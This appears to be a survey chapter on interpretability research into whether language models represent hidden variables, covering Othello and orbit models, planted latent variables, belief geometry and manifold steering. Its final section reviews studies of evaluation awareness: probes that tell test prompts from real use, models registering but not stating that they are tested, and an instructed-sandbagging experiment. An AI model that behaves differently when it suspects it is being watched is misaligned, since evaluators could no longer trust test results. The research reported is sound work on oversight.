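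A network may track a state for one task without relying on it when it learns another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this. A small set of examples never fully determines how to answer new cases, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize from them in one way rather than another. If a network has learned to represent games as board positions, it should treat two transcripts alike when they lead to the same position, even in an unfamiliar task.

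For Othello, the test has four steps:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, so that the correct answer depends only on the board.
2. Choose 100 transcripts and fine-tune a copy of the trained network to predict their labels.
3. Repeat this with new labels until there are 100 separately fine-tuned copies.
4. Give every copy the same new transcripts and compare its answers for pairs that lead to the same board and pairs that lead to different boards.

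Since the labels are random, nobody can say what the right answer is for a board that a copy has not seen. The test measures only the pattern of agreement:

respecting state = P(same answer | same board)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same answer | different boards).

Both measures are needed because a network that always output 0 would treat inputs with the same state alike but would fail to distinguish different states. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

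A transformer trained on Othello and then on a set of small tasks scored 0.703 for respecting state and 0.624 for distinguishing it. A transformer that learned the same tasks without earlier training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so training on the game did not improve either score. Four other network designs, which process a sequence one step at a time, became better at respecting state after training on the game but worse at distinguishing it. Networks with better scores also learned more easily to answer real questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs.

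The networks tended to group boards by their legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one. In the random-label tasks, all five designs gave more similar answers to two different boards when the boards had the same legal moves than when their legal moves differed.

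*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces this tendency to the training signal. Some squares make no difference to the next legal moves, so the part of the gradient that comes directly from the next prediction does not train the network to represent them. The network can still learn about them because later positions in the sequence use the information and because the same weights are useful for other inputs.

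These results are compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board. A network's activations may contain both the board and the order of the moves, and fine-tuning on 100 examples can pick up either. A low score therefore shows that the network most readily uses something other than the board for a new task, though its activations could still contain the board. The Othello test also covered only openings of up to ten moves. The researchers chose these because two random full games that reach the same board are nearly always reorderings of the same moves, which a network could detect without tracking the board.

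### Orbits and Newton's law

The same study includes a test of whether a network learns a physical law. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of the positions of its sun and planets. The network predicted later positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

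F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The network did poorly on an inductive-bias test based on masses, relative positions and velocities, often treating similar physical states differently and different ones alike. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the forces on the planets in our solar system, using the correct forces at 1% of the observations. Its predictions were poor. A simple method that was given the true physical states did well by averaging the forces at the two most similar labelled states.

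They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in many solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples produced five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. Such a search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule, so these results are better evidence that the network had no consistent law than that it had a different law for each sample.

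Missing information may explain part of this failure. A planet's acceleration is Gm/r², where m is the sun's mass, so the planet's own mass hardly affects its path. But the force on the planet is proportional to its own mass, which the network could barely infer from the positions. Two other results avoid this problem. In the test on our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces within each orbit so that the masses cancelled out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal their masses, and still got the wrong formula.

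A deeper difficulty is that accurate prediction does not require a force. The researchers generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. For a single planet and its sun, this produces the same path as Newton's law. A network could therefore use the earlier positions to work out the ellipse and then move the planet along it. Alternatively, it could use the approximation

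next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²,

with the acceleration given by Newton's law. The training text does not favour either method.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that the design of the network can determine which model of orbits it learns. With a long context, transformers learned a Keplerian model based on the shape of the whole orbit, and with a short context they learned a Newtonian one based on local forces. The paper also identifies obstacles in the original set-up. For example, the network treated each small range of coordinates as a separate token, and it started training with no information about which ranges were close together in space. The 2025 result therefore doesn't show a general limit on what transformers can learn from orbits.

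### Tracking a state and representing a law

A network has to keep track of the current board or a taxi's location in its activations, but it can store the rules of Othello, the street map and the law of gravity in its weights. Probing activations for the current state therefore does not test whether the network has learned the rules, map or law, and a network that fails a test of them may still represent the current state.

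The evidence that a network tracks states is strongest for Othello-GPT trained on random games. Linear probes can read the board from its activations, editing the encoded board changes its predictions correctly, and its behaviour remains consistent over long continuations. The taxi networks also encoded the current intersection, but the researchers did not test whether editing it would change the route. The orbit study did not probe the activations for positions, velocities or masses, so it provides little evidence about whether that network tracked the physical state.

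The evidence about laws is weaker and more mixed. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that Othello-GPT learns an internal model of the game's rules as well as its board. The network must compute something equivalent to those rules wherever its predictions are right, but the neuron studies suggest it does so largely in pieces. The taxi networks had an inconsistent map even though they nearly always predicted a legal turn. The first orbit network did not apply Newton's law to new tasks. Later work suggests that a network with a short context can learn a Newtonian model from the same kind of data.

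## Hidden variables in natural-looking text and in pretrained models

When experimenters write the generator, they can calculate the ideal belief after every token. Nobody can do this for ordinary text, because nobody knows all its hidden causes or their probabilities. Researchers who study more realistic text therefore have to accept less certainty. Some add one known variable to otherwise ordinary text, some prompt a pretrained model with text from a source they control, and others search a model's activations for the geometry of beliefs without knowing what the beliefs would be about.

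### A variable planted in ordinary text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea used one language model, Gemma-2-2B, as a teacher to write the training text for another. Jerpelea chose eight unrelated directions in the teacher's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and Jerpelea steered the teacher along one at a time as it wrote. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours, so each direction lasted about 20 tokens on average. The result reads like slightly clumsy web text, and the active direction is a hidden cause that influences every word but never appears in the text.

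The teacher reprocessed the plain text at every token, with no trace of earlier steering. The probability of a token therefore depends only on the visible text and the current direction, so the update formula given earlier yields the ideal belief. The entry in row i and column j of T(x) is now the probability of moving from state i to state j, multiplied by the probability the teacher gives token x when steered along direction j.

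The evidence is weak, at about 0.05 to 0.1 nats per token. A tenth of a nat is roughly the difference between giving a word a probability of 0.011 and 0.010. If every token were 1.1 times as probable under the true state as under a rival, 20 tokens would multiply the odds in favour of the true state by about 6.7, but the state has usually changed by then. Even the ideal observer identified the right state only 76% of the time.

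Jerpelea trained a student transformer with 110 million parameters from scratch on about 102 million tokens of this text, then used a linear probe to map its activations to the ideal beliefs. For comparison, Jerpelea trained a second student on text without the ring structure, in which the teacher was equally likely to jump to any of the other seven directions. Jerpelea tested both students on the same ring-structured documents.

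| Reader | Fit to the ideal beliefs (R²) | Share of tokens with the right state |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 0.762 |
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 0.577 |
| Student trained on random jumps | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Guessing | 0 | 0.125 |

A third student, trained on unsteered text from the same teacher, gave a poor fit. Its guesses about the state were still better than chance, because the eight directions also occur in natural text. So training on the steered text added information about the planted variable.

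Most of the fit does not depend on knowing how the states follow one another. The student trained on random jumps could recognise each state from the words and came within 0.08 of the ring student. Jerpelea attributes this gap to the ring student's knowledge of which states can follow which. To check, he compared the two on the opening stretch of each document, before the first change of state, where that knowledge is of little use, and the gap disappeared. If the gap came from the ring student's greater familiarity with this kind of document, it should have appeared there too.

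This design also partly separates beliefs from forecasts. In Mess3, each belief about the hidden state corresponds to one next-token forecast. In the planted corpus, a given direction favours different words in different passages, so a probe that works across documents cannot rely only on the probabilities of a fixed set of tokens. But Jerpelea did not edit the student's activations, so the experiment does not show that the student uses the estimate.

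### A misleading ring and a fainter one

Jerpelea also tested whether the student arranged the eight states themselves in a ring. He averaged the activations for all tokens written in each state and plotted the eight averages along the two directions in which they varied most. In layers 9 to 11, the averages formed a ring in the right order.

He calls this result a trap. Just after the teacher moves from state 2 to state 3, the student's activations may still carry information about state 2. The average for state 3 then includes some of states 2 and 4, because the previous state is always a neighbour. Suppose the eight states had unrelated representations, all perpendicular and of length 1, and each average were 80% its own state and 10% each neighbour. Neighbouring averages would be 1.00 apart and all other pairs about 1.14 or 1.15 apart. A plot of the two leading directions would then show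 a perfect ring, even though the student had never arranged the states in one.

Jerpelea therefore recalculated the averages using only tokens from before the first change of state. The ring vanished from the plot. He next looked for a ring in any plane by fitting

average for state i ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8),

where u and v are two directions in the activations. The fit explained 38% of the variation among the eight averages at layer 11. There are 2,520 ways to order eight states around a ring, and the true order gave the best fit of them all. For the other two students, the true order fell in the middle of the ranking.

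The rank is strong evidence that the student learned something about the order, but the effect is modest. Averaged over all possible orders, a fit of this kind explains about 29% of the variation. The faint ring may also come from the student's beliefs about which state is active. A student that has learned the ring will give a little probability to the neighbours of whichever state seems active, since the state may just have changed. Averaging activations that encode such beliefs would bring neighbouring states closer together. The student would still have learned the order, but the result would not establish that it has a separate map of the states.

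### Estimating a mean and a spread

A pretrained model has already learned from ordinary text, so researchers can control only its prompt. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a normal distribution. The distribution's mean and standard deviation (its spread) are the hidden causes. Each number is one token, so researchers can compare the model's forecast for the next number directly with the true distribution. After about 100 numbers, the two matched closely. That is too few numbers to trace a smooth bell curve, so the model seems to have a prior bias toward this shape.

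Sarfati and colleagues then collected activations for means from 300 to 700 with a spread of 100, and for spreads from 20 to 200 with a mean of 500. Each set of activations lay along a smooth curve. Linear probes could tell the nine means apart with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate as the pairs of means got higher, because the direction in the activations that corresponds to a higher mean changes along the curve.

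In a test of how the estimate changes, the first 1,000 numbers came from a distribution with a mean of 300, and then the mean switched without warning to 700. The mean of the model's forecast soon moved to the new value. The forecast's spread widened at the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to 100. Over a series of such switches, the model adapted faster each time.

The team compared this with a Bayesian observer who assumes that the source never changes, and so effectively averages all the numbers seen so far. After 300 numbers from the new source, this observer's forecast would have a mean of about 392 and a spread of about 196, while the model had settled near 700. The comparison rules out this observer but not Bayesian updating in general, because an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also discard old evidence after a switch and be less certain for a while.

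These results don't show whether the model encodes an estimate of the hidden parameters or only a forecast of the next number. Once the model has seen many numbers, its best forecast is a normal distribution with the estimated mean and spread, so anything that encodes the forecast also encodes both parameters. A test that distinguishes the two needs a process, such as Random-Random-XOR, in which some hidden states give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later tokens.

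A full posterior would also include the uncertainty about the mean. If the numbers have a spread of 100, that uncertainty is about 10 after 100 numbers and 3 after 1,000. This barely affects the forecast of the next number, whose spread should be 100.5 in the first case and just over 100 in the second. But if the source is constant and the next 100 numbers average 600, an estimate of 500 should rise to 550 in the first case and only to about 509 in the second. The curves in the activations are indexed by mean and spread, so they do not show whether the model also represents its uncertainty about the mean.

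### Steering along a curve

Because of the curvature, the usual method of changing the model's estimate doesn't produce the intended activations. To raise the estimate of the mean from 300 to 500, an experimenter would add half the difference from the average activation for 300 to that for 700. This would reach the point for 500 if the points lay on a straight line, but the midpoint between two ends of an arc is not on the arc. In a semicircle of radius 1, for example, the midpoint is at the centre, one unit from every point on the arc.

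Sarfati and colleagues found that straight-line steering brought the mean of the forecast to 500 but made the forecast much too wide. They then drew a smooth curve through the average activations for the intermediate means and steered along it. This manifold-aware steering shifted the mean while keeping the spread close to 100. A related method, which followed changes in the probe directions instead, worked only between about 300 and 500.

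The wide forecast may reflect indecision between two means. Someone who thought means of 300 and 700 equally likely would give a forecast with a mean of 500 and a spread of about 224. In the triangle of beliefs for Mess3, the point halfway between two corners represents this kind of indecision. Straight-line steering is clearly wrong if the aim is a confident estimate of 500, but the result may be partly an undecided estimate rather than a meaningless one.

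Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, extended the comparison to Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". For days, months, letters and ages, they fitted a curve through the average activations for each answer. Moving the activations along the curve from one day to another shifted the model's answer through the days in between. Moving them in a straight line made the probability jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes raised the probability of unrelated tokens. On average, the outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer than those along the straight line to outputs the model produces without intervention.

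Some of this advantage was inevitable, because the curve passes through the model's activations for the intermediate answers. The team also ran the test in reverse, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting path resembled the fitted curve more than a straight line did. Still, the day of the week here is the answer to a question, so the experiment tests how to edit a quantity, not whether a model infers an unseen cause.

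Fitting such a curve takes information that is rarely available for natural text. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier methods need labelled examples of each value and require knowing in advance whether the values form a line or a circle. They propose a method that doesn't need labelled averages. Curved paths are also not always necessary. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which applies the idea to the personas a model can adopt, reports that straight and curved paths nearly coincide where the underlying surface is almost flat.

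### Equal forecasts and unequal evidence

The question of whether models keep track of how much evidence supports an estimate has since had a direct test. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters on a simple task, a coin with an unknown chance of heads. An observer who starts with no preference and has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of heads of

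(k + 1) / (n + 2).

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give a forecast of 0.5 for heads on the next toss. After one more head, the first forecast rises to 0.6 and the second only to 0.512.

The researchers measured what they call the weight of a belief, the number of new tosses that the old estimate counts for. They gave a model some evidence, added m new tosses, and measured how strongly its final estimate depended on the old proportion of heads (a) and on the new one (S). The weight is then

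w = m × a / S.

For example, if 16 new tosses follow and the old proportion affects the final estimate four times as strongly as the new one, the old evidence has the weight of 64 tosses. An ideal observer would weight the old evidence by the number of tosses already seen, whether the prompt lists them one by one or gives only the totals.

The models did not behave this way. Across the nine models, 64 tosses carried the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when the prompt listed them and 9 to 151 when it gave the totals. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. Even when both kinds of prompt led to the same estimate, the same 16 new tosses usually moved it by different amounts. But when models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the 64 tosses carried the weight of 58 to 67 with either kind of prompt.

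The team also steered some of the models towards the answer that a different record of tosses would have produced. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new tosses removed this change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. The researchers conclude that the models store an answer without the evidence behind it, and reread the text to work out how much weight to give it.

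This fits the earlier theoretical point that a transformer, unlike a recurrent network, need not carry a complete belief forward because it can attend to earlier positions. The steered answer also persisted in Qwen3.8-27B, in which three of every four layers use a recurrent state instead of such attention. The theory would suggest this result, but one model is too few to establish the cause. A transformer could still respond correctly to new evidence by recalculating the posterior each time, but the inconsistent weights show that these models often did not, unless they wrote out the counts.

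### Readable beliefs that do not guide the output

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* also uses hidden Markov models, where the ideal posterior is known, but puts their output in the prompts of pretrained models. For one generator with three hidden states, a linear probe on Qwen-3-1.7B recovered a noisy version of the expected fractal. The model had not been trained on this generator, so it had to infer both the generator's rules and its current state from the prompt.

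The probe's success did not reliably show what the model used. When the generator's state changed slowly and its symbols were unreliable, the probe could already read the ideal belief from the first three layers. Yet replacing all the activations in those layers with those from another sequence did not change the forecast as the other sequence's belief required. Probes could also recover simple statistics about which symbol tends to follow which, but changing those had almost no effect on the forecasts for this generator. The most effective edits targeted an estimate based on a short window of recent symbols. The paper concludes that these models approximate the posterior from such windows rather than updating optimally over the whole sequence.

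In OLMo-2-1B, the ideal belief could also be read from the activations, but no edit produced the right forecasts. The measure of success compares the edited forecast with the ideal one, and this model predicts the sequences poorly even without edits. The failure therefore shows that the activations contain information about the posterior that the model does not turn into good forecasts.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied a user's preferences, a hidden cause closer to those of ordinary conversation. In each of five rounds, Gemma-2-9B had to recommend one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, stops and price. It was then told which one the user preferred. For instance, if the user chooses a direct flight over two cheaper ones, it becomes less likely that price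 matters most to them. The exact posterior over the user's preferences can be computed for this task.

The study compared the original pretrained model with one version fine-tuned to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and another fine-tuned to predict the user's actual choice.

| Model | Same recommendation as the Bayesian assistant | Accuracy after an edit to the belief |
|---|---|---|
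| Pretrained only | Close to chance (1/3) | Not reported here |
| Trained on users' choices | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Trained on the Bayesian assistant | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The last column shows how well the models' recommendations changed, or stayed the same, as the edited belief required. Chance is about 0.5. Linear probes found no clear sign of the posterior in the pretrained model. They recovered it fairly well from the model trained on the Bayesian assistant and less well from the model trained on users' choices, which made little use of the posterior.

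Even in the best model, editing a single position and layer had no effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to edit eight layers at 33 positions to get an effect, which suggests that the information is spread out. The belief was still readable in the upper layers, but editing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

The fine-tuned models never received the posterior as a target, so a belief-like state can arise from training on recommendations alone. The pretrained model's result is more relevant to what text prediction teaches. In a 9-billion-parameter model, general pre-training produced neither a linearly readable estimate of this hidden cause nor good recommendations. A larger model might do better, and a probe for a different form of the estimate might find one.

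### Searching without a known variable

Stories have hidden features, such as mood and genre, but no exact posterior over them. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, used a model's own judgments instead. After each sentence of a story, they asked Llama-3.1-8B how happy, sad or frightening the story was on a scale from 0 to 10. Linear probes then predicted these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without the question. The typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

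Steering towards one emotion changed the ratings for that emotion and for related ones. Steering towards sadness, for example, raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. So the model keeps information about mood as it reads, and that information affects its later answers. But the study does not compare the ratings with a known cause of the text. A rating of 7 for sadness is also ambiguous, since the model could be confident that the story is fairly sad or unsure whether it is very sad.

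Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief-like structures without choosing a variable. If a model keeps a probability distribution over three hidden states, its activations should fill a triangle, as they do for Mess3. Levinson took the 16,384 features a sparse autoencoder had identified in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and grouped those that write to similar parts of the residual stream. He then fitted triangles and higher-dimensional simplexes to each group's activity on web text. The method recovered all five generators in a test on a small transformer trained on five known generators at once, and it produced 13 candidates on Gemma.

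A triangular shape alone does not show that a model encodes a belief, because it may be what Levinson calls a tiling artifact. If one feature is active in recipes, one in legal documents and one in dialogue, a fitting program can place them at the corners of a triangle and give every token a position in it. But if each feature only covers its own kind of text, the position adds nothing to what the most relevant feature already provides. In a real belief the proportions matter, so a passage that is probably a recipe but may be a shopping list should lead to different predictions from one that is certainly a recipe.

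Levinson therefore tested whether the position in the triangle predicted the model's token probabilities better than any single feature in the group. He did this for the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most, once with samples near the corners and once with samples from the interior. Of the 13 candidates, three passed near the corners and four passed in the interior. Two passed both tests, so five passed at least one.

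For comparison, Levinson grouped features at random and kept the three groups that passed the same geometric screening. According to the main text and the rows of the results table, none of the three passed either test, but he writes in the table's caption that one passed in the interior. If the caption is right, one of three random groups passed, compared with five of 13 candidates, which is almost the same rate. Even if none passed, the contrast is weak, because if the five passes were spread by chance over all 16 groups, none would fall in the three random groups about 29% of the time.

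Another limit of the test is that a position in a triangle can beat the best single feature without representing a probability distribution, because it combines information from several features. Levinson raises this possibility for the group with the strongest results. That group's position beat its best single feature for all 50 tokens in both tests, but its 26 features had no consistent interpretation, and the group did not qualify for the steering test.

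Both prediction and steering supported only one candidate, a group of six features that seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Near the corners, its position was a better predictor than the best single feature for 98% of the tokens. Steering towards a corner produced text of the expected kind 42% of the time, the highest score of any group, though one random group reached 36%. In the interior, where a mixed belief should matter most, the position predicted worse than the best single feature. The second-person corner was also doubtful, because a language model used as a judge could rarely recognise its typical texts. This leaves a plausible distinction between first-person and third-person text, which is often visible in the words themselves.

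None of these studies compares a pretrained model's activations with an exact posterior over an unstated cause of text that people wrote. The planted-variable study comes closest. In it, a small student transformer learned to track the variable from the words alone, but the study didn't show that the student used its estimate. An experimenter could test this with the same corpus. Because the teacher supplies the correct token probabilities for every state, the experimenter could edit the student's belief and check whether its forecasts change by the right amount, both for the next word and after the state has had time to change.

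## Whether models register who or what produced a prompt

The most direct cause of a prompt is its sender, which may be a person who wants help, a researcher running a test, or another program. Most research on this cause examines whether a model's activations differ between prompts from tests ("evaluation") and prompts from ordinary use ("deployment"). Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for anything from a detectable difference in activations to a model's written remark that a prompt looks like a test.

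Researchers know only which collection a real prompt came from. They can therefore test whether activations separate the collections, but not whether a model assigns each prompt the right probability of being a test.

### Probes for tests and ordinary use

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt, so a useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Suppose three test prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three ordinary prompts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The test prompt scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so raising them all by the same amount would not change it.

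In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They built one probe by asking the model questions such as whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation, adding either "yes" or "no" after each question, and taking the difference between the average activations for the two answers. They then measured how far the activations for other prompts pointed in that direction. On 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half typical of tests and half of ordinary use, the probe distinguished the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598, and random directions 0.517. A probe built from the same dataset reached 0.829.

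Nguyen and colleagues chose each probe's best layer using the same prompts on which they report its score, so these figures are somewhat inflated. The probe also scored some users' maths questions as test-like when they resembled benchmark problems, an early sign that it might be detecting style.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that the signal increased with model size, following a power law. But it measured the signal as the distance of a probe's AUROC from 0.5, so an AUROC of 0.2, which means the probe usually ranks the prompts the wrong way round, counted as much as 0.8. The paper also excluded the Qwen models, whose scores had not risen with size, citing possible contamination of their training data.

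Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within each family and found no such law. Among six Qwen 2.5 models, AUROC peaked at 0.792 with 3 billion parameters and dropped to 0.690 with 7 billion. In three Gemma 2 models, it fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as size increased. The highest score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Memorisation of the dataset probably does not explain these results, because the models could not reproduce the rest of a question from its first 60% and predicted the questions' text less well than that of similar questions.

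*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest set of probes, covering 35 open models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama again had the best score, 0.860, and the lowest was 0.595. The best layer was typically just before the middle of the network, at a median of 46% of its depth. Most models scored close to 0.5 when averaged over all layers, so the distinction is readable at some layers but not at others.

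### Base models and fine-tuned models

A model could learn to distinguish real users from evaluators in pre-training, from text alone, or in the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared these stages using Olmo 3, whose developers released versions from each stage of training. They built probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in how they described the sender, for example as "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". They then tested the probes on questions from an honesty benchmark and messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

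The probes could separate the two groups even in the base models, which had only learned to predict text. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and changed little after that. The probe directions before and after supervised fine-tuning were about 44 degrees apart in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34 degrees in the 32-billion-parameter model. The angle between the later stages was less than 4 degrees. Pre-training therefore seems to produce a version of the distinction, which supervised fine-tuning changes substantially.

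Fine-tuning may affect what models can report more consistently than it affects probe scores. When Nayan and colleagues asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test, instruction-tuned versions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher in AUROC than their base versions. With probes, the instruction-tuned version scored higher in four of 11 pairs and lower in seven.

### What models represent and what they say

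Probes often separate the two kinds of prompt better than models do when asked. Manek's 1-billion-parameter Llama had the highest probe score of any model in that study, but it gave a usable answer for only 60% of prompts when asked, and only 50.8% of those were correct. In the larger survey, the best model reached an AUROC of 0.714 when asked, compared with 0.819 for human readers. Models with stronger probe signals were no better at answering.

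The two measures are also only weakly correlated across prompts. Heidari and colleagues collected three answers to each of 1,000 benchmark prompts from six models, and had another language model rate how strongly each answer showed awareness of a test. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored zero. The rank correlation between these ratings and the probe readings stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions. The correlation is low partly because such remarks are rare. If 6% of answers score above zero, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.41.

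Commercial models show a similar gap. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Without being asked, it mentioned being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a way to translate activations into text. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, one translation included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had not mentioned a test. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that such translations indicated awareness of a test in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. However, programming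 tasks differ from everyday chat in many ways besides who sent them. Dubach notes that the system learns only to make translations from which it can reconstruct the activations, and that their inner-monologue style comes partly from its initial training text. The phrasing is therefore not a literal record of a thought.

### What steering changes

Steering at a single layer often has very little effect on what models do. Nayan and colleagues added the probe direction at one layer in Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B and Qwen3 8B, then asked the models to tell test transcripts from ordinary ones. The AUROC of their answers changed by at most 0.017.

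Nguyen and colleagues found a similar result on a different task. They instructed their model to do badly on multiple-choice questions, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a probe direction at one layer recovered less than 5% of the loss. Adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%, so the model could respond to information about its situation.

Steering several layers at once has a larger effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Nayan and colleagues added the direction at layers 4, 9 and 15, and the AUROC of the model's answers fell from 0.676 to 0.552. Random vectors of the same size changed it by only 0.009. On the Situational Awareness Dataset, the steered model labelled every ordinary prompt as a test. Steering also raised or lowered the model's rate of compliance with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points.

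The researchers suggest that the information is spread across layers, so editing one layer is not enough. That would fit the flight-recommendation study, where editing a model's belief about a user required changes at eight layers. But the three-layer experiment used a different model from the single-layer ones and a stronger edit overall, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of layers.

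AUROC can also miss an effect of steering. If steering makes every prompt seem more like a test by the same amount, the prompts' ranking and the AUROC stay the same, even if the model now classifies them all as tests. The single-layer result shows that steering barely affected how well the models distinguished the prompts, but not whether it shifted their answers overall.

Heidari and colleagues measured such a shift in what models wrote and found that steering at one layer could be enough to produce it. Steering towards the "evaluator" side raised the average awareness rating, on a scale from 0 to 3, by up to 0.2 in the larger Olmo model, 0.7 in the smaller one and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. These edits were strong, with added vectors up to as long as the average activation, and some produced empty answers in Qwen3-32B.

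Even a direction that changes a model's behaviour may not encode only the idea of being tested. Across 35 models, telling a model that a grader would assess its response lowered compliance with harmful requests by an average of 4.8 percentage points, but steering Llama towards "evaluation" raised it. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues warn that such a direction can overlap with one that controls refusal, so steering along it can change a model's behaviour without changing any estimate it has of who sent the prompt (*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, 2026). Steering along other directions can also make a model talk about being tested. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20B along features related to sycophancy, the tendency to please the listener, raised evaluation awareness about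 as much as steering along features related to scheming.

### Style or source

Benchmark questions often have a fixed layout, with numbered problems or lettered options, while people write to chatbots more freely. A probe could use layout to distinguish benchmark questions from chatbot messages, even if the model encodes no estimate of who sent the prompt.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It trained one probe on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and users' messages of similar length. The training data for a second, "paired" probe also included users' messages that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of dialogues in a reasoning benchmark. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

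| Prompts | Usual probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of benchmark dialogues | 0% | 100% |
| Users' messages | 0% | 0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output depended almost entirely on the layout. Rewriting users' messages in a formal academic style, without the benchmark layout, barely changed the output, so the probe was responding to structure rather than formality.

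Devbunova takes the paired probe's success as evidence that activations also contain information about context. But the probe's test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the datasets. The opening line of an everyday dialogue gives almost no sign that it belongs to a benchmark, so a perfect score on those lines is suspicious. Both probes also classified every prompt from two collections of safety tests as ordinary use, so neither had learned to recognise tests in general.

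Layout is still evidence about the sender. Suppose one prompt in 100 is a test, and a multiple-choice layout is 50 times as common in tests as in ordinary use. Seeing that layout should raise the probability of a test from 1% to about 34%. If the writer also says they are a student revising for an exam, the layout has another explanation, and the probability should fall. A layout detector would give the same reading in both cases, but an estimate of the sender should also take the writer's statement into account.

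Nayan and colleagues tried Devbunova's prompts on 32 models. When asked to pick out the tests, the best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B scored 0.508, down from 0.676 on ordinary transcripts. Probes built from a separate set of contrasting prompts did better, averaging 0.70 at their best layers in ten Gemma models, compared with 0.73 on the Situational Awareness Dataset. Layout is unlikely to explain all of the probes' performance, though the tests and users' messages still differed in subject matter.

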